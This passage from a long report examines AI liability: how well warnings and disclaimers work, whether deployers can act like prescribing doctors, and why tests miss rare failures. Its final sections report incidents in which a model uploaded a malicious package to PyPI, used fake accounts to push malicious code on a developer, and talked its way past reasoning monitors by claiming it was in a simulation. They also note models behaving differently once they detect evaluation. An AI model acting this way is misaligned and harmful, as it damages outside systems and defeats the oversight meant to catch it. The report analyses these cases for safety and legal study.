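| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Suppose that half of the people in a study see a label, and that half of everyone in the study behaves safely. A correlation of 0.18 then means that 59% of those who saw the label behave safely, against 41% of those who didn't. With a correlation of 0.39, the figures are about 70% and 30%. The averages come from different studies, so the table doesn't follow one group of people through all the steps. Still, the gap in the last row is large, and it didn't arise because the safe-use labels were easier to understand.

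Safe-use labels were probably more effective because people can follow them by taking a small, specific step and still keep the product. Geistfeld similarly distinguishes warnings about use from warnings about remaining risks. The warning "This agent may occasionally take destructive actions" doesn't describe a safer way to use the agent, so it belongs with the labels that were less effective at changing behaviour.

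More recent research on e-cigarettes is encouraging about the earlier steps. UNC Hussman, the University of North Carolina's journalism school, describes a 2025 meta-analysis covering 22,549 people in which warnings reduced interest in vaping and made users more inclined to quit. The researchers found no sign that the warnings pushed people towards cigarettes. But intending to quit comes before the last step, where older studies of such labels found the weakest effect.

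Warnings in contract terms usually fail because few customers read them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Opening the licence was easy, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding it. The lawyers of a large company that buys an AI agent may read the terms more carefully, but a developer has little reason to think that an ordinary customer has learned anything from them.

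An on-screen notice is at least visible to the user, but it appears every day. In *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, Conzola calls the "familiarity effect" one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings. The better people know a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings.

This warning fatigue can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments, two in the field and one with brain scans, on people who see many routine computer notifications. These people may become used to security warnings they have never seen before, even though they can tell the two apart if they stop to think. The effect was weaker for warnings that looked different from notifications or required a different response. The usual chatbot notice, by contrast, is the same small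 line of text whether the user has asked for a poem or for a safe dose of a medicine.

### Why safe experience weakens a warning

People learn about dangers from what they read and from what happens to them. Those who read a description of the odds tend to give a rare outcome too much weight, while those who learn the odds by trying something repeatedly tend to give it too little. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) summarises earlier experiments on this difference, including work that Ralph Hertwig, Barron and two others published in 2004.

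Users may ignore warnings about rare dangers partly because most never experience one. If an agent fails once in five million tasks, a person who gives it 1,000 tasks has a 99.98% chance of seeing no failure. People also pay most attention to their latest results, which are nearly always good when the danger is rare.

People do learn to be careful from common errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that went wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. Even the 10% rate is 500,000 times the agent's rate of one in five million, so the agent's users would not learn caution this way.

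How much risk people take also depends on the order in which they learn about it. In the four experiments in *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions From Experience*, 489 people sampled risky options before choosing. They took more risk when they learned what the outcomes were worth only after seeing how often each one occurred. AI users often learn in that order, since they see for months that odd behaviour is rare before they hear how much harm it could do.

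Barron and colleagues directly tested whether a warning still works after a run of good luck. Students from several universities chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise took away $15. The warning identified the risky button, the size of the loss and the exact odds. Half of the students received it before their first choice and the rest after their fiftieth.

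In the second study, with 67 people, everyone saw what both buttons would have paid in each round. By the halfway point, both groups had therefore had the same warning and watched the same 50 safe rounds, in a different order. In the second half, people with the early warning pressed the risky button 53% of the time, and people with the late warning pressed it 80% of the time. A third study, with 46 people, postponed any loss to the end of the session and found a similar gap, 46% against 71%. (The first study had also found a gap, of about 19 percentage points, but it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

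Habit explains some of this, because people who had been pressing the risky button tended to keep pressing it. Barron and colleagues estimated that habits from the first half accounted for between 10% and 30% of the difference. The rest came from people giving the late warning less weight. In a fourth study, 60 people watched the first 50 rounds and began making choices only in the second half. The timing of the warning then made no significant difference, and even the people warned early pressed the risky button 77% of the time. An early warning seems to work best when it arrives just as people start making their own decisions.

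The risky button paid about 11.5 cents on average, so ignoring the warning was profitable, and the late group's choice wasn't simply a mistake. But when Barron and colleagues fully described both buttons to another 50 people, who had no experience of either, only about a quarter preferred the risky one. Safe experience had led the late group to accept a risk that most people turned down when they only read a description of it.

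The finding about timing is not settled. Speekenbrink and Harvey expected that more experienced people would respond less to a warning label, but the amount of experience made no difference. Their labels also sometimes increased risk-taking.

Ben Newell, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, found that information about disasters can make people more willing to risk them. In a UNSW article (2015), he describes a simulated world in which people, mostly students, chose 400 times which of three villages to live in. One village was safe but earned them few points. The second earned them more, but disasters struck in 10 of every 100 rounds and hit a small share of its houses. In the third, disasters struck in only 1 of every 100 rounds but did large-scale damage. Participants became more willing to live in the dangerous villages when they saw reports of what had happened in every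 village, including those they had not chosen.

Such reports can backfire because an accurate history of a rare danger consists mostly of rounds in which nothing happened. Newell suggests giving people totals over long periods, such as the number of major floods in 50 years. For the company that runs 100,000 agent tasks a year, "one in five million" per task could become "about an 18% chance in the next ten years", which is equally true but much harder to dismiss.

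Laboratory gambles are good at isolating causes because experimenters control what each person knows and when, but they are a poor guide to the size of those effects outside the lab. The worst loss in the button studies was $15, and a chance of one in 1,000 is 5,000 times greater than one in five million. The person who pressed the button also bore the loss. A user whose AI agent may damage a stranger's records has even less reason to give up the convenience.

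### Warnings that deter people, and warnings that attract them

Some real warnings fit the pattern in the button studies. In 1995 the FDA ordered its strongest type of warning for cisapride, a stomach drug with about five million users, after 61 reports of harm, including four deaths. According to a study cited by Barron and colleagues, use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among people who had taken it before. This was not a controlled experiment, and people who had done well on cisapride had a good reason to be less worried. Prescriptions also depend on doctors.

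A warning can also deter people from something they need. In 2004 the FDA ordered the same type of warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and teenagers who take antidepressants. It too had more effect on new prescriptions. But untreated depression can lead to suicide, so a warning that keeps young people from treatment can cause deaths as well as prevent them. Researchers still disagree about whether this one caused deaths. An alarming notice on a useful AI system could do similar harm on a smaller scale, for instance by stopping someone from getting good advice about a symptom.

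Other warnings draw attention to the behaviour they warn against. Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026), in *Warning*, argue that this is most likely when people would not otherwise have thought of the behaviour. If it is usually rewarding and rarely goes wrong, those who try it will then do it more and more. The paper's experiments on risky clicks supported both predictions. A developer who warns customers not to switch off an agent's approval requests might run into this problem. Some customers would learn from the warning that they could switch the requests off, do so, find that work went faster, and have no trouble for years.

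A warning about side effects can make a product more appealing. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* reports four studies in which people saw advertisements, some with such a warning, for products such as cigarettes and artificial sweeteners. The warning could backfire in this way if people had seen the advertisement some time earlier or if it concerned future use. The proposed explanation is that people think in more general terms about things distant in time, so they give less weight to the side effects and more to how trustworthy the message seems.

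### Experiments on AI disclaimers

Most people already believe the usual chatbot notice that AI can make mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Respondents also marked words in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. Helpful marks outnumbered unhelpful ones by about four to one for "Verify the results", but by only 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes". Several people wanted to know how often the AI was wrong and in which subjects. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which has a commercial interest in how much warning the public wants, but the paper's advice to avoid vague, repeated warnings agrees with the research on warning fatigue.

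Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least some of the time, though people may check less than they say. About one in nine said they checked when something looked suspicious, which would miss errors that look plausible.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which medical students worked out diagnoses with ChatGPT, some with the standard notice and others without it. The notice made no significant difference to how they used the advice, according to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). One trial cannot prove that the notice never works, and medical students are not ordinary users, though they should be better than most people at spotting a bad diagnosis once they are on their guard.

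Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it, which other researchers often conflate. A warning can make people doubt an answer more without making them rely on it less. In one experiment they review, warning people that AI is unreliable lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Of all the measures they review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed results.

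*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most favourable result for a disclaimer. In the study, 400 people were given two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and asked to estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again. One group's advice came with a standing notice encouraging them to verify it. A second group's advice had highlighting on the words for which the model's confidence was lowest, and a third group's advice only implied the answer.

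All three aids could reduce reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the notice helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the reasoning questions. The study may overstate the notice's benefit because participants had to work out their own answer first. Bo and colleagues required this to make people engage with the task, but many chatbot users ask for an answer before they have thought about the question.

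More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people caught more errors on three kinds of task after reading where the AI tended to fail. In another experiment, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. In a third, people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. This method can help with a rare failure only if the model is less confident than usual when it fails.

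The errors in these experiments were frequent enough to study with a few hundred people, and participants lost little by making a mistake. We cannot tell from the results how users would respond to a warning about a disaster that almost none of them will see. The effect would probably be even weaker, because fewer errors would remind people of the warning.

AI models have largely stopped including medical disclaimers in their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released from 2022 to 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers stating that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no such disclaimers.

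Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it may be more useful to a patient than a statement about what the model is. They also tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice that a company displays on its website or app. They report a similar fall for medical images, to 1.05%, but their rates for the individual 2025 models average about 10%, mainly because Google's Gemini still gave many disclaimers. Even in 2022, the model's disclaimers did not closely match the danger of the topic. They appeared in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a confident mistake could poison somebody.

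### What a user can do with "AI can make mistakes"

A person who takes a warning about rare AI failures seriously could stop using the system, check everything it does, or check only what looks wrong. Stopping gives up all the system's benefits to avoid a very small risk. Checking only what looks wrong misses failures that appear normal.

Checking everything an agent does is expensive. The agent in the earlier example does $10 million of damage once in five million tasks, an average of $2 a task. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends five minutes checking each task, the checks cost $2.50 a task, which is more than the damage they could prevent even if the employee never misses anything. The checks would also catch ordinary mistakes, which may be reason enough to do them. But a company that runs 100,000 tasks a year would go 50 years, on average, before the disaster happened, and few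 employees would stay alert for it that long.

Users of an agent may also check too late. A chatbot's user can look up a doubtful answer before acting on it, but an agent acts before its user reads its report. By then, the agent may already have deleted someone else's records, and its report might not mention them.

A notice would be more useful if it told users to withhold passwords that the agent does not need and to require approval before it deletes anything on an outside system. This would be a safe-use warning, the kind that did best in the meta-analysis. The password instruction is stronger because the customer can follow it once, during setup, whereas the approval instruction requires a decision every time the agent asks. An employee who has approved several hundred harmless deletions has had much the same experience as the students who played 50 safe rounds before anyone warned them.

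## Can professionals and businesses that deploy AI take the doctor's place?

The learned intermediary rule assumes that a trained professional will act on a warning that an ordinary person might ignore. An AI developer could make the same argument about its deployers (the hospitals, software companies and other businesses that use its models). The strength of that argument depends on how well doctors act on warnings and how closely deployers resemble doctors.

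### How doctors respond to drug warnings

Nancy Gellner died while taking cisapride, a stomach drug that Johnson & Johnson sold in the United States as Propulsid. Cisapride can cause fatal heart rhythms in patients with certain illnesses or those taking certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA decided that these patients should not take it. The agency strengthened the boxed warning on the label, and the manufacturer sent doctors a letter.

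*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before these warnings with the year after, using records from two managed care organisations and a state Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The share of cisapride users with a recorded reason not to take the drug fell from 26% to 24% in one managed care organisation, from 30% to 28% in the other and from 60% to 58% in Medicaid. The figures were little better for patients who had just started on cisapride.

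Poor communication between doctors explains only part of this. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills describes another study, which found 4,414 cisapride prescriptions that overlapped with a drug the label prohibited taking with cisapride. The same doctor had prescribed both drugs in half of these cases.

Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, could poison the liver. The FDA wanted doctors to catch the damage early with regular blood tests. It raised the number required in the first year from six to eight and then to twelve, and sent doctors letters about the changes. *More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (2001), a newsletter article, reports the results of a 2001 study by Graham and colleagues. The share of patients who had a liver test before starting the drug rose from 15% to 44.6%. But in the final period, only 33.4% had a test after one month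 of treatment, and 13% after five months. Fewer than 5% had all the tests.

Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who received no warning, so we can't tell what would have happened without one. Cisapride had carried a boxed warning since 1995, so Smalley and colleagues could measure only what the stronger version added. The number of cisapride users in their data fell by about 10%, from 24,840 to 22,459. If doctors had become warier of prescribing the drug to anyone, fewer people would have been in danger even though the percentages barely moved. Insurance records also can't show whether a doctor knew about the risk and thought it worth taking.

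Some warnings do change prescribing. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning about possible psychiatric side effects of montelukast, an asthma drug. Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, found that new use fell by nearly 30% and stayed down, while total use was only about 5% lower two years later. The COVID-19 pandemic began at the same time, but use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising, so the warning probably caused most of the fall. Sankar, Swanson and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Fluoroquinolone Prescribing Rates With Black Box Warnings*, found that prescriptions for fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics, also fell after FDA warnings.

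The record on cisapride itself was better in the Netherlands. De Bruin, Panneman and colleagues (2002), in *Use of Cisapride with Contraindicated Drugs in the Netherlands*, estimated that by 1998 cisapride users were taking the dangerous combinations only about half as often as would be expected by chance. The time they spent at risk still rose, from 40 to 63 days in every 10,000 days of cisapride use, mainly because doctors were prescribing one of the other drugs, the antibiotic clarithromycin, far more widely. Every Dutch pharmacy also had software that checked new prescriptions for interactions, so the lower-than-chance rate may be partly due to pharmacists and their software.

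In the American studies, doctors responded to warnings mainly by starting fewer patients on a drug. They were much worse at identifying the patients at risk and at keeping up precautions for months. This is a problem for the learned intermediary rule, which courts justify by the doctor's judgment about each patient. Prescribing a drug less overall can also do harm. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* links FDA warnings to a fall in prescriptions for a drug that helps people stop smoking, which may have harmed public health.

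The rule can still be justified despite these findings because it also assigns responsibility. A patient can sue a doctor who ignores an adequate warning. Similarly, it might make sense to hold an AI deployer responsible even if it is a poor safeguard.

### Why doctors override alerts

Doctors may not read a letter about a drug, but prescribing software can warn them about a particular patient as they prescribe. They still dismiss most of these warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of alerts about dangerous drug combinations. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put the figure at 79.8% in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*.

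Many overrides are sensible. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software had classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides saw a need for a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. A single pair of blood-thinning treatments caused almost half of the alerts. Across the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of how much harm doctors let through.

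An employee who approves an agent's requests without reading them will also be right nearly every time, so a manager might not notice the habit until the employee approves a request that should have been refused.

### Do experts catch an AI's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but even they were wrong more often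 than right when the suggestion was wrong.

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors were offered correct advice throughout, and the other half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The group offered the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment.

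No group worked without AI, so part of that gap may have come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. All the doctors in the trial were trained, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

Experts may be more careful when the work is real. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Clinicians can also trust AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten, but also describes clinicians who dismissed useful advice or lost trust sharply after seeing an error.

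As in the studies of ordinary users, errors in these studies were far more frequent than rare failures would be. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms and half of the written cases, often enough for an attentive expert to become suspicious.

There is little evidence that simply warning experts would help. In the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, ChatGPT's standard notice made no significant difference to the medical students. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, some participants took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the system more. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes an experiment in which explanations of the AI's reasoning did not fully protect clinicians from a biased model.

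Changes to how people work look more promising. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that trainee teachers were harder to mislead if they made their own decision before seeing the AI's. How easy it is to correct the AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. But if a deployer makes staff work out every answer first, it loses much of the time that AI was supposed to save. The method is also less suited to agents that act on their own than to AI that offers advice.

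### How deployers compare with doctors

A doctor can serve as an intermediary because of several abilities that deployers have to different degrees.

| | Understand the risk | Weigh it case by case | Intervene in time | Refuse the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing doctor | Usually, from training and an approved label | Yes, for each patient | Often, by monitoring the patient or stopping the drug | Yes |
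| Hospital using diagnostic AI | Partly, from test results | Only if a doctor reviews each result | Sometimes, but rarely in an emergency | The hospital can, but its staff may not be able to |
| Company building on a model | Partly, from the system card and its own tests | Rarely, because it sets rules for many tasks at once | Yes, if it builds in limits beforehand | Yes, but other models may fail in similar ways |
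| Individual directing an agent | Seldom | In principle, for each task | Rarely, because the agent acts first | Usually at home, often not at work |

Of the businesses that deploy AI, hospitals look most like the doctor, but having a doctor on site is not enough to fill the doctor's role. In *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, Duffourc and Gerke (2024) imagine two AI tools that give no reasons a person can follow. One reads head scans by itself, and nobody looks again at the scans it reports as normal. The other suggests why a patient in the emergency room cannot breathe properly, and a doctor then chooses the treatment. Duffourc and Gerke think the learned intermediary defence is more likely to succeed for the second tool, because a doctor oversees it. But they note that the doctor may have no way to check the suggestion before the patient needs treatment. The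 defence could then protect the developer even though the doctor was unable to judge whether the suggestion was right.

The buyer may also need its own warning. In Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical (2017), the maker of a surgical robot had warned the surgeons who used it, but the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker also had to warn the hospital, because a surgeon is not an intermediary between the manufacturer and the hospital that buys the machine. By the same reasoning, a developer that warned only the engineers who install an agent might still have to warn the company that employs them.

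A software company that builds a product on someone else's model can test the product, but testing is unlikely to reveal a rare failure. The company would have to run about 15 million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in five million. It can do more by limiting the damage in advance, such as by keeping backups, restricting the agent's passwords and blocking it from deleting anything on outside systems. The company can take these precautions without knowing which task will go wrong. In some respects, they give it more control than a doctor has over a drug that the patient has already swallowed.

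But a doctor owes a professional duty to the patient who may be harmed, while the company has no professional relationship with the accounting firm whose records the agent may destroy. The company owes its customers a working product and has a commercial reason to let the agent do more with fewer interruptions.

Individual users are the least suited to take the doctor's place. An employee whose manager has told the whole department to use an agent has about as little choice as Leslie Uloth had about working on the refuse truck. People who use a chatbot for themselves often have no intermediary. Duffourc and Gerke describe a man of 50 with heartburn, nausea and shoulder pain who consults a general chatbot. It tells him that it is not qualified to diagnose him, then lists acid reflux ahead of a heart attack and advises him to see a doctor as soon as possible. He takes "as soon as possible"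 to mean his afternoon break and has a heart attack that morning. Jamie Lanphear, who writes for defence lawyers, warns that a disclaimer may not be enough when the design of an AI health tool invites people to rely on it.

### Sophisticated users and bulk suppliers

Developers could also turn to rules that courts use outside medicine, such as the sophisticated user doctrine. Under this doctrine, a manufacturer need not warn people about a danger they already know or should know from their training. In Johnson v. American Standard (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician said he had breathed toxic gas produced by heating refrigerant. The California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer because technicians with his training should have known about the hazard.

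The bulk supplier doctrine covers materials such as sand and industrial chemicals, which may arrive by tanker with no package to label. A supplier can often rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn the people who handle the material. In Webb v. Special Electric (2016), the California Supreme Court set two conditions for a broader version of this defence. The supplier must have warned the buyer, or have known that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on. The supplier in that case had sold asbestos to Johns-Manville, a company with long experience of the material, but it had not established this reliance, and it lost.

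A similar rule applies to component parts. Duffourc and Gerke explain that a component maker must warn the company that buys the part about the part's inherent risks. It generally has no duty to warn the final consumer unless it knew, or should have known, that the part would become unreasonably dangerous in the finished product. A developer whose model runs inside hundreds of other companies' products would like to be treated as a component maker, since it may not know who the final users are.

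These rules fit AI models only in part. Industrial buyers can look up the dangers of sand, and most of those dangers are the same everywhere. The developer may be the only one who knows the details of a rare AI failure, and even a customer with excellent engineers is not sophisticated about a danger that nobody has described to it. A sand supplier also loses control of the sand on delivery, whereas many AI developers run the model on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives up most of this control and so has a better claim to be a bulk supplier.

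Even if these doctrines fit AI perfectly, they would leave design claims open, because they only determine who must receive a warning. Under the Third Restatement, a component maker is still liable for harm caused by a defect in the component itself. If the agent's destructive behaviour comes from the model, and the developer could have reduced it at reasonable cost, the customer's expertise is not a defence to a design claim.

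### The case for making deployers responsible, and the case against

The best argument for treating deployers as intermediaries is that they know where the AI will be used. A developer can't foresee every hospital ward or accounting system, but the deployer chooses the task, the staff and the permissions. A deployer that bears none of the cost of an accident has too little reason to choose carefully. Duffourc and Gerke note that hospitals already owe patients reasonable care in selecting AI tools, maintaining them and training staff to use them. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would protect developers partly because professionals stand between them and the public.

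Many professions already work this way. In Mata v. Avianca, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court opinions invented by ChatGPT, and the judge sanctioned the lawyers. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers remain answerable for whatever they sign, regardless of the tool that drafted it, and that a long run of accurate text increases the danger because it makes a lawyer relax just before the fabrication appears. The paper's mathematical account of why this happens rests on a highly simplified model of how AI generates text, but the point about trust doesn't depend on it. In medical imaging, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) found no framework that transfers accountability from people to software.

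The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has made the best-known argument on the other side. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had helped make those mistakes likely.

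Elish's argument does not excuse everyone who works with AI. The lawyers in Mata had time to look up six cases, and checking any one of them would have revealed the problem. An employee who approves an agent's four-hundredth deletion is much less likely to notice that the files belong to a stranger. It would be unfair to blame the employee as much as the lawyers just because they were all the last people to see the AI's work. The employer is a better candidate for the doctor's role than the employee, since it decided what the agent could reach.

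Another objection is that the developer may be relieved of responsibility without anyone else becoming responsible. Duffourc and Gerke find that a patient could go uncompensated if the AI worked as designed, the manufacturer followed the safety rules and the hospital used the tool sensibly. The same can happen with drugs, when a careful doctor prescribes a properly labelled medicine and the patient suffers a known side effect. But the accounting firm, unlike that patient, never accepted the risk in return for a benefit. A customer that had taken every reasonable precaution with the agent would also have a good defence against the firm's negligence claim.

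*A New Intermediary* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, suggests that a drug maker might one day rely on an AI system instead of a doctor to evaluate a drug's risks for a patient. The AI might well have more information about the drug than the doctor does, but a patient cannot sue it for malpractice because it is not a legal person. Unless the AI's developer or deployer were liable for its mistakes, the drug maker would have passed its duty to warn to something that cannot pay damages.

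A developer could improve the arrangement by following Merck's example. In the Mazur case, Merck discharged its duty by getting the CDC to promise that patients would receive warnings. A warning would be useless to the accounting firm, but a developer could require its customers to keep backups and limit what the agent can delete. It could also check that they had complied, although Merck did not have to check that the CDC kept its promise.

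Even then, the developer would have reason to improve the agent itself. Suppose customers' staff stopped 45.5% of its destructive failures, the same rate at which the very experienced radiologists overcame a wrong suggestion. The average loss would fall from $2 a task to about $1.09, so a safeguard that prevented the damage and cost the developer 50 cents a task would still be worth adding.

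## Do developers know enough to give an adequate warning?

A useful warning tells people what may happen, how often, to whom, and what they can do about it. By the time Glynn Davis took his polio vaccine, Wyeth could have told him all of this, including the rate of less than one case of polio per million doses. The developer of the AI agent knows that the agent sometimes damages systems it should not touch, but may not know how often this happens, which tasks cause it, or whose records will be lost.

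The rate for the vaccine became known only after the vaccine was in public use. AI developers may also learn of a failure only after release if it is too rare to appear in their tests.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure in each test is p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of this result, the developer solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

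The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate after n tests with no failures. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they are compatible with | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses a day |
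|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in ten million | 10 |

The same arithmetic applies to vaccines. If a million people had taken the Sabin vaccine in a trial and none had developed polio from it, the result would have been compatible with a rate of three cases per million, more than three times the rate the Surgeon General announced.

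A developer might be able to run 30 million tests of short chatbot answers, but tests of agents take much longer. According to Anthropic, each run in which its models broke into real systems involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Running 30 million ten-hour tests in a year would require about 34,000 copies of a model working continuously. Most agent tasks are shorter, but the developer would have to repeat the tests for every new model.

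Somebody must also check the results. If the checker catches only a fraction s of the failures, the bound rises to 3/(s × n), so missing half the failures doubles the bound. People cannot read millions of transcripts, so developers use AI models as checkers, which can be misled. Anthropic found that one set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst of its four incidents. The model's reasoning included an argument that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated that argument as valid. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

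### Why tests can miss what happens in use

The rule of three works only if the tests are a random sample of real use, which AI tests seldom are. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, while trying to solve a hacking exercise. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and couldn't be solved within its permitted scope, so running more of the usual tests would not have covered this case.

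Repeated tests are not independent. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents were attempts at the same exercise, and in all four the model attacked the same company. Developers who run one exercise 10,000 times learn a lot about that exercise but little about other tasks.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the result does not show what they would do to a real system.

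In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Customers would benefit from improved training, but not from better behavior that depends on detecting an evaluation.

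Attackers are a further problem because they don't choose prompts at random. If only one prompt in a billion makes a model misbehave, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

Updates make earlier test results less relevant. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80% of Anthropic's simulated runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The rate fell in this case, but another update could raise it, and tests of the previous version would not show the increase.

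### One kind of failure, three different rates

Even after a failure, a developer may struggle to estimate how often such failures happen. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, reported six harmful runs among the 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. By September the company had found a seventh harmful run and searched 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of about one in 69 million. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the rate was 80%.

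These figures differ so much because they describe different conditions. Many of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, while all of the 141,006 runs did. The simulation recreated the circumstances in which Mythos 5 had gone wrong. None of the three figures is the rate for an ordinary customer. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack and the normal safeguards are on. A developer that published only "one in 69 million" would mislead most readers, even though the count is accurate.

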